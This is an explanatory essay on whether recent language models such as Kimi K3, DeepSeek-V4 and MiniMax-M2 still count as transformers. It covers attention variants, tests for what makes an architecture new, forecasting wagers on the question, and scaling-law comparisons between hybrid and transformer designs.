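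Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training (the long first stage of training on text), explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* He recalls that the earlier hybrid looked just as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time. At a larger scale, however, it had clear deficits in complex multi-hop reasoning, which combines facts from several places. For example, a question might ask where a report's author was born, when one passage names the author and another, far away, gives the birthplace.

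MiniMax then developed a substitute test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. Sun did not know whether the test would still predict real performance at a larger scale, or whether the model had other weaknesses that nobody had measured. Finding out would have required expensive experiments, and linear attention was meant to save computation.

His other reasons concern engineering. Linear attention was far more sensitive to low numerical precision. It also complicated prefix caching, which means processing the shared beginning of many requests once and reusing the result. With a KV cache, the software can reuse the entries up to any token. A recurrent state mixes all the earlier tokens together, so the software can reuse it only if it saved a copy at the right point. Speculative decoding, in which the model checks several guessed tokens at once,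 has a similar problem when the model rejects a guess and has to go back. Sun thought all of these problems looked solvable, and Moonshot has since dealt with at least one. When Moonshot launched K3, it acknowledged that KDA made conventional prefix caching harder and contributed a solution to vLLM, a widely used program for running models (Kimi, 2026).

MiniMax also tried to convert a full-attention model by further training, so that parts of it would attend only to a window of recent tokens. Performance fell noticeably as texts grew longer. Sun thinks this happened because the attention heads that retrieve distant information form early in pre-training, and later training can hardly change them. This is evidence against converting a finished model to sliding windows, which cut off distant tokens entirely. It is weaker evidence against a hybrid that has the same mix of layers throughout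 training.

Reports of the decision often went further than Sun did. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* called the results "definitive" and wrote that the more efficient methods had crippled multi-hop reasoning. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025), who works on hybrid models, objected that MiniMax had never declared efficient attention dead. Sun's text supports this reading, since he wrote that efficient attention had "some way to go" and that MiniMax was still working on it.

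MiniMax (2025) posted the account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on 30 October, the day Zhang and colleagues submitted the Kimi Linear paper, which reached the opposite conclusion. Both results may well be right. Kimi Linear has about twice the share of full-attention layers, and its delta rule can correct an outdated entry, which Lightning Attention cannot. But MiniMax's problems appeared only at scale, and Kimi Linear was small. K3, a later hybrid of this kind, reached high scores at 2.8 trillion parameters. But Moonshot has no full-attention version of K3 to compare it with, so a modest loss in multi-hop reasoning could have gone unnoticed.

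MiniMax moved to sparse attention for its next generation instead of returning to linear attention. Hugging Face's *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) describes a diagram that a MiniMax research lead published in May 2026 and that most observers took as a preview of the M3 model. According to the company's own figures in the diagram, MiniMax Sparse Attention reads a million-token prompt 9.7 times as fast and generates text 15.6 times as fast. Sparse attention avoids the fixed-size memory that had caused MiniMax trouble, because every earlier token stays in the cache and the model only reads fewer of them.

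### Where the designs stood in November 2026

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, combines recurrent layers with sparse attention. It became available in October 2026, and Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Raschka found that it keeps K3's 69 KDA layers but replaces all 24 full-attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention. For each query, an indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier positions, about 0.2 per cent of a full context of a million tokens. Tokens it doesn't select remain in the cache, and it can select them for the next query. GLM-5.3-Flash also combines KDA with sparse attention.

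K3.1 Pro is among the strongest models whose design is public. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that it ranked first among open-weight models, and thirteenth overall, on Agent Arena, which rates models on real users' sessions. The outlet says the sparse layers are meant to lower the cost of processing long texts. Moonshot also trained K3.1 Pro with extensive reinforcement learning, so its improvement over K3 doesn't measure how much the new layers contribute.

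The table counts a layer as full attention only if each query can attend to every earlier token individually.

| Model | Date | Sequence mixers | Full-attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | January 2025 | Linear attention and full attention | 10 of 80 (13 per cent) |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | Full attention | 62 of 62 |
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | KDA and full attention | 7 of 27 (26 per cent) |
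| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | June 2026 (report) | Compressed sparse and heavily compressed attention | None |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | KDA and full attention | 24 of 93 (26 per cent) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | Compressed sparse attention; sliding window only in two layers | None |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | KDA and sparse attention | None |
| AliceAI 80B | November 2026 | KDA and full attention | About 1 in 4 |

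All of these models still use softmax attention. Even in K3.1 Pro, about a quarter of the layers apply a softmax to the tokens they select and rely on a cache that grows with the text. The rest of the design and training has changed less. All of these models still predict text token by token, and DeepSeek and Moonshot still train with gradients from backpropagation, although both now use Muon, a newer method for turning gradients into weight changes.

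### What can outsiders infer about closed models?

OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest models only through their own services, as news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* notes, so outsiders can't inspect the layers. Google doesn't publish the design of its strongest models either. All three companies' models may use full attention throughout, a hybrid like K3's, sparse attention like DeepSeek's, or an unpublished design.

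A long context window is poor evidence for any of these, because K3 and DeepSeek-V4 both handle a million tokens with quite different layers. Speed is only slightly better evidence. A service that is nearly as fast on long texts as on short ones probably uses something that takes less computation than full attention, but not necessarily a recurrent layer. DeepSeek calculates that V4.1-Flash, which has no recurrent layers, needs only a quarter more computation per generated token at a million tokens of context than at 4,000. Outsiders also cannot see how much hardware a company assigns to each request, or whether its prices reflect its costs.

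OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, both open-weight, combine full attention with sliding windows, and Sun recommends them to readers interested in that design. They offer a clue to the companies' closed models, but a model meant for other people's hardware may differ from one that a company runs in its own data centres.

It is even harder to infer a closed model's architecture from its performance. K3.1 Pro is the top open-weight model on Agent Arena, so the twelve models above it are all closed. Their developers may have a better sequence mixer, but they could also have gained the same lead with any of the designs in the table by using more training compute, better data or more reinforcement learning.

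## By what test would a model count as a new architecture?

Even when a developer publishes a model's full design, people can disagree about whether it is a transformer. Kimi K3 has a fixed-size memory in about three quarters of its layers, as a recurrent network does, and uses softmax attention in the rest. Anyone who wants to bet on the question needs a rule for such cases, and four kinds of test are available:

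- Mechanism: does attention do most of the mixing between positions?
- Memory: does the amount the model stores grow with the text, or stay the same?
- Lineage: did engineers reach the design by editing a transformer?
- Consequence: does the design change scaling curves, hardware needs or the tools for analysing models?

The six test cases below are the 2017 transformer, DeepSeek-V4, K3, a network built only from Mamba layers, a looped transformer and a text diffusion model. The diffusion model starts from a passage of masked or random tokens and uses a transformer to revise all of them together over several rounds.

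### A wager with a loose term

Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a bet that depends on this question. According to the proposition reproduced in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a "Transformer-like model" will still be state of the art in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet yes and Rush bet no.

The proposition doesn't define "Transformer-like". One commenter on the Manifold page complained that the wager's site gave no details and asked whether mixtures of experts count. Another, who had talked to Rush, replied that they do as long as the experts are transformers. A third asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which combines attention with Mamba layers, but neither man ruled on them in the thread. The question of hybrids is now more important, because several of the leading open-weight models are hybrids.

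In the 2022 interview with Potts, Rush said he made the bet because of S4, a state-space model and a forerunner of Mamba. He wanted to see whether S4 or "some other qualitatively different architecture" would come to dominate. A pure Mamba model at the top of the benchmarks would presumably have won him the bet.

He also recalled looking back over five years of transformers and finding that code from 2017 was still close to current practice. Requiring a transformer to stay close to that code would be a strict test. A programmer who had only the 2017 code would have to rewrite most of the attention code to build DeepSeek-V4, yet DeepSeek calls V4 a transformer. Rush could claim a win on V4 by this standard, and Frankle would have good reason not to concede.

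The wager is still open. Neither man appears to have published a fuller definition, and Rush said in 2022 that he expected to lose. Even a precise definition might not settle the wager, because closed models hold many of the top scores and their developers don't disclose which layers the models use. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), a similar forecasting question scheduled to resolve on 2 January 2027, has the same problem.

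### Counting the attention

Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has a much more careful rule, a version of the mechanism test. A model counts as a transformer if attention layers do most of the mixing between tokens, whether they use softmax attention, linear attention or "other direct variants of the attention mechanism". Models that rely mainly on recurrence, convolution or state-space operations don't count. The rule's examples are Mamba, S4 and the recurrent model RWKV.

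These two lists overlap. Mamba-2's update is linear attention with a forgetting gate, so a network built from it counts as a transformer under the rule, but the update is also a state-space operation, which the rule excludes. Dao and Gu proved that the two descriptions give the same function. Plain linear attention, which has no gate, also fits both lists. The rule admits it by name but excludes recurrent networks, and linear attention is one.

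In one sentence of their summary, Zhang and colleagues call KDA a "linear attention module" and refer to its "finite-state RNN memory". *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026), from the American research institute Ai2, lists Kimi Linear among the models that mix attention with "linear recurrent layers". If KDA counts as attention, all 93 of K3's layers are attention layers and K3 is plainly a transformer, but if KDA counts as recurrence, only 24 of them are. A survey of the transformer's rivals by Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) sorts them into attention variants, recurrent networks, state-space models and hybrids. This is a reasonable way to organise a literature, but a single layer can belong to the first three groups at once.

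For hybrids, the Manifold rule requires attention to account for more than half of the mixing, "measured by parameter count in the relevant layers". Kimi's model card for K3 lists 69 KDA layers and 24 full-attention layers but doesn't give their parameter counts. For attention to reach half, each full-attention layer would need nearly three times as many mixing parameters as a KDA layer, which seems unlikely. So K3 probably fails the rule if KDA counts as recurrence.

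Parameter count is also a strange measure of mixing, because the step that moves information between tokens, the weighted average, has no parameters. An attention layer's parameters are in the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. Counting what K3 stores gives the opposite result, since the cache of the 24 full-attention layers makes up about 99 per cent of it at a million tokens. Neither figure measures how much each kind of layer contributes to the answers. An experimenter could disable one kind at a time and compare how much performance drops, but a hybrid learns to divide the work between its layers, so it might fail whichever kind is disabled.

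The rule has a similar flaw in how it treats mixtures of experts. It counts them as transformers if their experts "use attention-based processing". But in K3 and DeepSeek-V4, the experts are parts of the per-position layers and contain no attention. Read literally, the clause would exclude both models, which was surely not the intention.

When the architecture is ambiguous, the rule is to go by how the developers describe it. Kimi's model card advertises a "New Architecture", but the launch post describes KDA and attention residuals as "two architectural updates". The title of the Kimi Linear paper calls the design an "attention architecture". A judge could use these descriptions to support either verdict.

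Other rules list how to treat the remaining cases, and the lists conflict. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* defines a transformer as a model with multi-head self-attention or a close approximation, position-wise layers and positional encoding. It allows recurrent connections and parallel decoding, so a diffusion model with a transformer inside qualifies as a transformer. Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* counts diffusion language models as meaningfully different from transformers. It also counts "a significant fusion of a transformer with other components", which would seem to cover K3 if K3 met the question's separate performance conditions.

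K3 has no separate positional encoding, because KDA's forgetting gates already carry information about word order. A strict judge using the component list could therefore disqualify K3 as a transformer for lacking a minor part of the 2017 design, even while accepting its recurrent layers.

### Measuring the memory

The memory test avoids arguments over names, because anyone who can run the model can carry it out. The test compares how many numbers a model stores for a text of 1,000 tokens and for one of 100,000. The number stored grows by a factor of 100 for the 2017 transformer and stays the same for a pure Mamba model. K3 stores about 108 million numbers whatever the length and another 12,288 per token, so its total rises from about 121 million to 1.34 billion, a ratio of 11. From 100,000 tokens to ten million, the ratio would be about 92. By this test, K3 resembles a recurrent network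 on short texts and a transformer on very long ones.

DeepSeek-V4 still counts as a transformer by this test. It merges tokens before storing them, but twice as much text still produces about twice as many entries. Excluding its short, fixed-size window of recent tokens, its ratio is also 100. A looped transformer can need more memory than an ordinary one, because each pass through the same layers produces new keys and values. Unless the passes share them, four passes need four times the cache.

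The test misclassifies a transformer whose layers all use sliding windows. Such a model applies ordinary softmax attention to, say, the last 4,000 tokens and discards everything older. Its memory stops growing at 4,000 tokens, so the test groups it with Mamba, although an engineer can produce it from a standard transformer by changing the attention mask.

Text diffusion is hard to classify for a different reason. A diffusion model may revise any token in each round, which also changes the keys and values at other positions, so the software cannot simply cache them. The model's working memory still grows with the passage's length, but it isn't a store of the past in the same sense.

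### Tracing the ancestry

The model in *DeepSeek-V4* is a transformer by lineage, but it makes many changes to the 2017 design. In that design a token has a separate key and value, whereas V4 uses one compressed vector as both. The 2017 attention weights sum to one. V4 adds a learned term to the softmax denominator, so the weights on actual tokens can sum to less than one, or almost to zero when no token is useful to a head. For example, the exponentials of candidate scores 2, 1 and 0 add up to 11.1. If the learned term were also 11.1, every weight would be half its usual size and the three would sum to 0.5.

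DeepSeek has continued to modify the transformer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* divides the network into an encoder and a decoder of 20 layers each, but both process text only from left to right, unlike the encoder in the original 2017 transformer.

K3 arguably has the same descent, since SemiAnalysis traces KDA back to softmax attention through Gated DeltaNet and linear attention. But the delta rule and fast-weight networks are older than the transformer, and engineers who started from state-space models arrived at closely related updates. If a laboratory had derived KDA's exact formula from state-space models, a strict lineage test would give the opposite answer for the same network.

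A worse problem is that a test classing every edited design with its parent would not have counted the transformer as a new architecture in 2017. The transformer was made by removing the recurrence from a recurrent network that already had attention.

One remedy is to ask how far the edits have gone. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* required a replacement to be "at least as different from Transformers as Transformers are from RNNs". That is a sensible threshold for the size of change people usually have in mind, but applying it requires a way to measure the difference. The difference in the equations can be very small, since removing the softmax turns attention into a recurrent network. The difference in training was large, because transformers could train on all positions of a text at once and the recurrent networks of the time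 could not. K3's recurrent layers can also train in parallel, so in this respect K3 is much closer to the transformer than an LSTM is.

### Looking at the consequences

That comparison already depends on what a design does in practice, which is the subject of the consequence test. The most informative evidence would be a change in the scaling curve. Suppose that a model's error, above some floor, falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute. A design that is 2.5 times as efficient needs 40 per cent of the compute to reach the same error at every scale. Suppose that another design starts level with the old one but has an exponent of −0.055. After the old design's compute has grown a thousandfold, it needs about 1.9 times as much compute as the new one to reach the same error. After growth by a factor of a million, it needs about 3.5 times as much, and the ratio keeps rising.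 These exponents are invented, but a steeper curve would be stronger evidence of a break than a constant saving, which better data or tuning can also produce.

Moonshot claims a saving of about 2.5 times for K3, but this is a constant factor and combines several changes. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) notes that hybrids can beat pure transformers in prediction error and on later tests. That makes hybrids a real alternative, but it doesn't establish a steeper curve.

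Hardware and software needs change more readily. K3 needed new kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors, and *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes the ones Moonshot published for KDA. But DeepSeek-V4 required similar work without having any recurrent layers. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) deals with a method in which the software guesses several continuations and the model checks them together. With an ordinary KV cache, each continuation adds its own entries, and the software deletes those of the rejected ones. V4 merges neighbouring tokens, so an entry may be valid only for the continuation that produced it, and the software has to track which continuation each entry belongs to.

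The effect on analysis tools depends on whether they look inside the network. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter transformer with a hybrid by examining their predictions for different kinds of token, which works for both because it needs only the outputs. To find where an answer came from, a researcher can delete one token's entry from a KV cache and see whether the answer changes. KDA's state has no separate entry to delete, so the researcher would have to rerun the text without that token's update.

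The consequence test measures what people care about, but it probably counts too many changes as breaks. Mixtures of experts greatly changed the hardware that large models need, but hardly anyone regards them as a break with the transformer. Two of the Manifold rules don't treat them as one, and neither did Rush, according to the commenter. The test also can't be applied early, because nobody knows a design's scaling curve before training several large models with it.

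| Design | Mechanism: mostly attention? | Memory | Lineage | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 transformer | Yes | Grows with the text | Edited from recurrent networks with attention | The baseline; a large change from recurrent networks |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Yes | Grows, but more slowly | Edited transformer | Much cheaper long texts; new serving software |
| Kimi K3 | Yes if KDA is attention, otherwise probably no | Large fixed part and a growing cache | Edited transformer, with older recurrent ancestors | New kernels and caching; better scaling claimed, cause unclear |
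| Pure Mamba | No, although Mamba-2 is equivalent to a form of linear attention | Fixed | Mainly state-space models | Cheap long texts; weaker retrieval of details |
| Looped transformer | Yes | Grows, possibly with each pass as well | Edited transformer | More computation from the same number of weights |
| Text diffusion model | Yes | Grows, but ordinary caching fails | Transformer inside, objective from diffusion models | Parallel writing; different serving software |

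Pure Mamba is the only design in the table that comes close to counting as new on every test. The looped and diffusion models mostly count as transformers because three of the tests are mainly about the mixer and its memory, and neither design needs to change the mixer.

### Components, links and paradigms

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark classified such changes in *Architectural Innovation* (1990), a study of why established firms fail, by whether they alter a product's components, the way the components fit together, or both. Replacing a component without changing how it connects to the others is "modular" innovation. Rearranging much the same components is "architectural" innovation, and changing both is "radical" innovation. Their main case was the equipment that prints circuits on silicon wafers. Engineers at Kasper, an established maker, examined a rival machine from Canon and dismissed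 it as a copy of their own. The two machines had similar parts, but the engineers missed the importance of how those parts interacted.

By these definitions, people discussing new architectures in AI often get the labels backwards because they look only at the mixer. Replacing full attention with KDA and leaving the rest of the stack alone is a modular change. K3's attention residuals are an architectural change because they alter how layers receive each other's outputs. V4's parallel running vectors and the loops of a looped transformer are also architectural.

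The architectural changes don't necessarily matter more. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) refines K3's method by letting a layer select from the changes that earlier layers made, instead of from their accumulated results. In a model of 7.6 billion parameters, it improved on the baseline by 8.2 per cent while adding only 0.008 per cent more parameters. This is useful, but it isn't much of a break, because engineers can add it to an existing model by further training.

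The scheme also fits neural networks badly because what counts as a component depends on the scale. Attention is a component of a layer, but its function is to link tokens, so replacing it is modular at one level and architectural at another. Henderson and Clark's grid also has no place for diffusion models, which can keep both the components and the links and change only the training objective. Their explanation of why firms fail is less convincing here too, because it relies on firms not seeing the significance of a rival's design, whereas AI developers can test one another's published designs directly. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes how the model's developers tested Moonshot's KDA and then adopted it.

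"Paradigm", the other borrowed word, comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn used it for a scientific achievement that a community takes as its model, and also for the shared problems, methods and standards around that achievement. The 2017 paper fits the first sense well, because thousands of researchers learned from it what a language model looks like. Work on shrinking the KV cache is the kind of puzzle-solving that Kuhn called normal science. His account also explains why better performance alone may not be enough for a new design to displace an old one, since a community has built its skills, software and standards around the old one. Rush told Potts that the wager was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

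Kuhn's revolutions, however, involve rival views of the world that lack a fully shared standard of comparison, while attention and its rivals can be compared in several ways. Zhang and colleagues could train a hybrid and a full-attention model on the same data and compare their scores, and Dao and Gu could translate one formalism into the other. Engineers also combine both kinds of layer in one network, which has no obvious counterpart among Kuhn's examples, such as the shift from Ptolemaic to Copernican astronomy.

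The term "paradigm shift" fits better when the goal of training changes. The Manifold market *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* puts Mamba and diffusion under non-transformer foundation models and reserves "paradigm shift" for ideas such as JEPA, LeCun's proposal to train models to predict abstract representations of missing content instead of the content itself. But an image version of JEPA that Meta published in 2023 was built from transformer layers, so a paradigm shift by that market's categories could leave the transformer in place.

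### An answer in five parts

Recording what a model does with each of the five design choices is more informative than deciding whether it is a transformer. For the sequence mixer, a workable test of whether a model has modified or replaced it is whether the model can go back to stored tokens, or small groups of them, once a query arrives. DeepSeek-V4 keeps this ability in a compressed form throughout, and K3 keeps it in a quarter of its layers, so both have modified the mixer, K3 much more than V4. A pure Mamba model has replaced it, whatever its layers are called. The test has the drawback of counting plain linear attention as a replacement too, contrary to the Manifold rule, but it classifies identical computations the same way.

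V4 and K3 moderately change the arrangement of layers, and the looped transformer changes it more because it reuses the same weights at several depths. Only the diffusion model has a pretraining objective that isn't based on next-token prediction. Tools and outside memory vary with the product, and a company could attach the same search engine and notes to any of the six.

All six keep the usual learning rule, gradient descent with backpropagation. A network with ordinary softmax attention but a completely different learning rule would still count as a transformer by the tests of mechanism, memory and lineage, although the new rule would arguably be a deeper change than any in the table.

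## Why has nothing displaced the transformer so far?

A pure Mamba network would come closest to a real break with the transformer, but none of the strongest models with published designs is one. The designs of the leading closed models are not public, so they may differ. The best explanation is that no rival has yet shown a lead over the transformer that grows as developers spend more on training, as the transformer's lead over the LSTM did. The better rivals' advantage looks roughly constant, and developers can get it by replacing only some of a transformer's attention layers.

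### Level and slope

A language model's error has a floor, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. The part above the floor, the excess loss, tends to fall as a power of the training compute C:

excess loss = A × C^(−s)

A sets the level of the curve and s sets its slope. Suppose an established design has A = 1 and s = 0.05, and a challenger has A = 1.1 and s = 0.06. Compute is measured in multiples of the amount used in the first test. The numbers are invented, but slopes of about this size are common.

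| Compute | Established design | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.727 |
| 1 million | 0.501 | 0.480 |
| 1 billion | 0.355 | 0.317 |

In the first test, the challenger's excess loss is 10 per cent higher than the established design's, and it would need nearly five times as much compute to match it. The curves cross where C^0.01 = 1.1, at about 13,800 times the original compute. At a million times the original compute, the established design needs 2.4 times as much compute as the challenger to reach the same loss, and at a billion times it needs 9.4 times as much.

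A laboratory that tested both designs at one small size would drop the challenger. If it tested several sizes, it could notice the challenger's deficit shrinking, from 10 per cent to under 3 per cent after a thousandfold increase, well before the curves crossed. Conversely, a challenger that wins a small test but has a shallower slope will lose at larger sizes.

A rival architecture can be useful without a better slope. One with the same slope of 0.05 and a level of 0.9 would need only about an eighth of the compute at every scale, and no developer would turn that down. But developers can match a constant saving in other ways, or add the rival's useful part to their existing design. They can't keep up with a steeper slope that way for long.

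### What happened to the LSTM

The LSTM lost to the transformer because it improved less with scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text about as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens. Larger transformers made better use of a long context, while the LSTM's gains from it soon levelled off.

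In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated how much the switch from LSTMs to transformers improved training efficiency. An earlier study had concluded that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several scales and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. By extrapolating this trend to frontier models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

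The large figure depends on extrapolation, since nobody has trained an LSTM with a frontier budget. The pattern is still informative, because most of the other innovations they tested changed the slope little. Years of refining the transformer changed it far less than the switch from LSTMs did. The fitted exponent was −0.089 for a historical transformer and −0.093 for a modern one, with an uncertainty of at most 0.001 on each. By those figures, the modern version's saving in compute grows by a factor of only about 1.9 when compute grows a millionfold.

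### Improvements that don't transfer

Proposed improvements to the transformer have a poor record. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt many published variants in a single codebase and tested them on the same tasks. Most did not improve performance meaningfully. Those that did were mostly small changes or had originally been developed in that codebase. The paper conjectures that many reported gains depend on details of the implementation.

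*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs at a range of sizes, including a form of linear attention called the Performer, convolutional networks and a network that repeats its layers. The ordinary transformer scaled best overall, but the best design changed from one size to another. Both studies predate the delta-rule layers in today's hybrids, so they are evidence about how often small-scale claims fail, not about KDA in particular.

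Differences in implementation can still distort comparisons between architectures. In *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained a KDA model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, following the recipe that Hatamizadeh and colleagues had used earlier the same year. Their model reached a perplexity of 15.73 on WikiText, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, while Hatamizadeh and colleagues had reported 16.81 for KDA. (Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.) That difference is larger than the one between the best and worst of the six recurrent designs that Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared, which ranged from 15.90 to 16.81. Siems and colleagues think their newer forget gate, taken from Kimi K3, may explain part of the difference, though it is a small detail of one layer that most comparisons of architectures would not mention.

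### The 2026 scaling comparisons

Siems and colleagues provide an outside check on Moonshot's comparison of Kimi Linear with full attention. They trained ordinary transformers, networks that use only KDA, and hybrids with three KDA layers for each full-attention layer. They trained each type at six sizes, from 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and on five amounts of text, from 6 to 50 billion tokens. Their own variant of KDA performed about as well as the original.

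All the models of a given size have nearly the same number of parameters, because the width of their per-position layers was adjusted to match. The transformer here uses QK-norm, which rescales queries and keys before the attention layer compares them. The table gives the loss on held-out text after 50 billion tokens. Its last column is interpolated between the measured runs.

| Parameters | Transformer | KDA only | KDA hybrid | Hybrid's lead | Tokens the hybrid needs to match the transformer |
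|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 million | 2.805 | 2.797 | 2.781 | 0.024 | 31 billion |
| 124 million | 2.549 | 2.529 | 2.515 | 0.034 | 28 billion |
| 302 million | 2.388 | 2.344 | 2.332 | 0.056 | 22 billion |
| 588 million | 2.277 | 2.239 | 2.228 | 0.049 | 27 billion |
| 983 million | 2.207 | 2.169 | 2.157 | 0.050 | 27 billion |
| 1.7 billion | 2.137 | 2.105 | 2.097 | 0.040 | 31 billion |

A lead of 0.04 means the hybrid gives the correct next token a probability about 4 per cent higher on average. Two identical runs differed by up to 0.002, so the leads are well above the noise. The hybrid reaches the transformer's loss with roughly 40 to 55 per cent less text. KDA without any attention also beats the transformer at every size.

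However, the size of the lead depends a good deal on the baseline. Without QK-norm, the largest transformer's loss was 2.163 instead of 2.137. A paper using that weaker baseline could have reported a lead of 0.066, but nearly two fifths of it would have come from omitting a simple improvement.

The hybrid's lead rises up to 302 million parameters and then mostly falls. Part of that peak probably comes from a weak transformer run. Ajroldi and colleagues (2026), whose training settings Siems and colleagues borrowed, got a lower loss, 2.378, from a transformer of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Measured against their results, the hybrid leads by 0.046 at 302 million parameters and by 0.041, 0.043 and 0.038 at the three larger sizes. A lead that was a constant percentage of excess loss would also shrink slowly, because excess loss falls as models grow. With the floor that Ajroldi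 and colleagues estimated (0.964), a lead of 0.046 at 302 million parameters should become about 0.038 at 1.7 billion.

The fitted curves point the same way, although a quick look at them suggests otherwise. The formula that Siems and colleagues used is

L = E + (A N^(−α) + B D^(−β))^k

where L is the loss, E the floor, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With the floor fixed at 0.964, the size exponent α is 0.431 for the transformer and 0.523 for the KDA hybrid, and the uncertainty intervals don't overlap. That looks like a better slope. But the outer exponent k moves in the opposite direction, from 0.423 to 0.388, and the data exponent β is nearly the same (0.372 and 0.374).

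What matters to a developer is how fast the loss falls when each increase in compute goes to the best mix of parameters and data. If compute is proportional to N × D, the excess loss then falls as compute to the power −s, with

s = kαβ / (α + β)

For the transformer, this gives 0.423 × 0.431 × 0.372 / 0.803, or 0.084. The figure is 0.085 for the hybrid and 0.084 for the KDA-only network. On this fit, the three designs have almost the same slope, and the advantage of the other two over the transformer is in the level.

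The answer is less clear if each design has its own floor. The hybrid's slope is then 0.101, against 0.092 for the transformer, but its floor is also higher, at 1.18 against 1.09. If these estimates are right, the hybrid would improve faster at first but eventually do worse than the transformer. The uncertainty intervals for the two floors overlap widely, so the data can't support either prediction. Siems and colleagues argue that the floor should be a property of the text and not of the model, which is a good reason to prefer the shared value.

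*Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the paper on Ai2's hybrid model, reaches the same result with different models. It finds that the exponents for a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent network are statistically indistinguishable. The clearest difference is in the coefficient on the part of the loss that comes from limited data, which is 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. With a data exponent of about 0.22, as in one of the hybrid's fits, the transformer would need roughly 1.8 times as much text to match the hybrid on that part of the loss. The table above implies a factor of between 1.6 and 2.3. The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that a more expressive layer makes learning more efficient by a constant factor without changing the exponents.

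But these experiments are small. The largest run by Siems and colleagues took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × training tokens. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025), an earlier systematic study of attention and Mamba, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters but stopped at a similar budget, 4 × 10²⁰. Its method suits the question well because it looks for the best model size for each design at each of five budgets. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took roughly 10²⁵ operations by the same estimate, about 20,000 times as many as the largest run by Siems and colleagues. Across that range of compute, a difference of 0.003 in a slope of 0.0845 would change the relative compute requirement by a factor of 1.4, and the current fits are too imprecise to rule out such a difference in either direction.

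Recurrent designs may also fall behind when trained on a lot of text per parameter. Companies often train models this way because a smaller model is cheaper to run. According to Siems and colleagues, Beck and colleagues (2026) found that transformers overtake xLSTM, a modern relative of the LSTM, under these conditions. Siems and colleagues did not see this happen with KDA. Their smallest hybrid's lead shrank from 0.034 at 6 billion tokens to 0.024 at 50 billion, but at 588 and 983 million parameters the lead grew slightly.

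Low loss also isn't enough to displace attention. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the network with only KDA and no attention averaged 54.1 per cent on nine common-sense and language tests, and the KDA hybrid averaged 53.9. But on FDA, which requires a model to extract facts from documents, the KDA-only network scored 30.4 per cent and the hybrid 64.8. Average loss barely reflects this gap because few tokens in ordinary text depend on finding one exact detail far back. A developer who looked only at loss might remove attention altogether, which would make the model noticeably worse for users with long documents.

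### Is the field stuck in a local optimum?

Łukasz Kaiser and Llion Jones, who both co-wrote the 2017 paper, disagree about what this record means. In San Francisco on 5 May 2026, Kaiser defended the transformer in a debate with Jones, now of Sakana AI, Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI and Adrian Kosowski of Pathway. Pathway's announcement, *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026), described the debate as a tongue-in-cheek boxing match with a clapometer to decide the winner. Pathway also develops a rival design, the Dragon Hatchling. The disagreement is serious, but the applause is not good evidence of which side was right.

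Jones thinks the field is stuck in a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse even though something much better lies further away. Taken literally, this seems wrong for the sequence mixer. Replacing three in four attention layers with KDA is a fairly small change that lowers the loss, and developers have adopted it.

The argument is stronger for designs less like the transformer. The challenger in the invented example above would look worse in every experiment up to nearly 14,000 times the original compute, and few laboratories would keep funding it that long. A new design also starts without the years of tuning that the transformer has had. As an example of such tuning, *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) fits formulas for the best learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and batch size (how much text goes into each step). The best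 learning rate depends mainly on model size, and the best batch size mainly on the amount of data. On a held-out model with 1.7 billion parameters, the formulas were still off by an average of 37 per cent for the learning rate and 22 per cent for the batch size.

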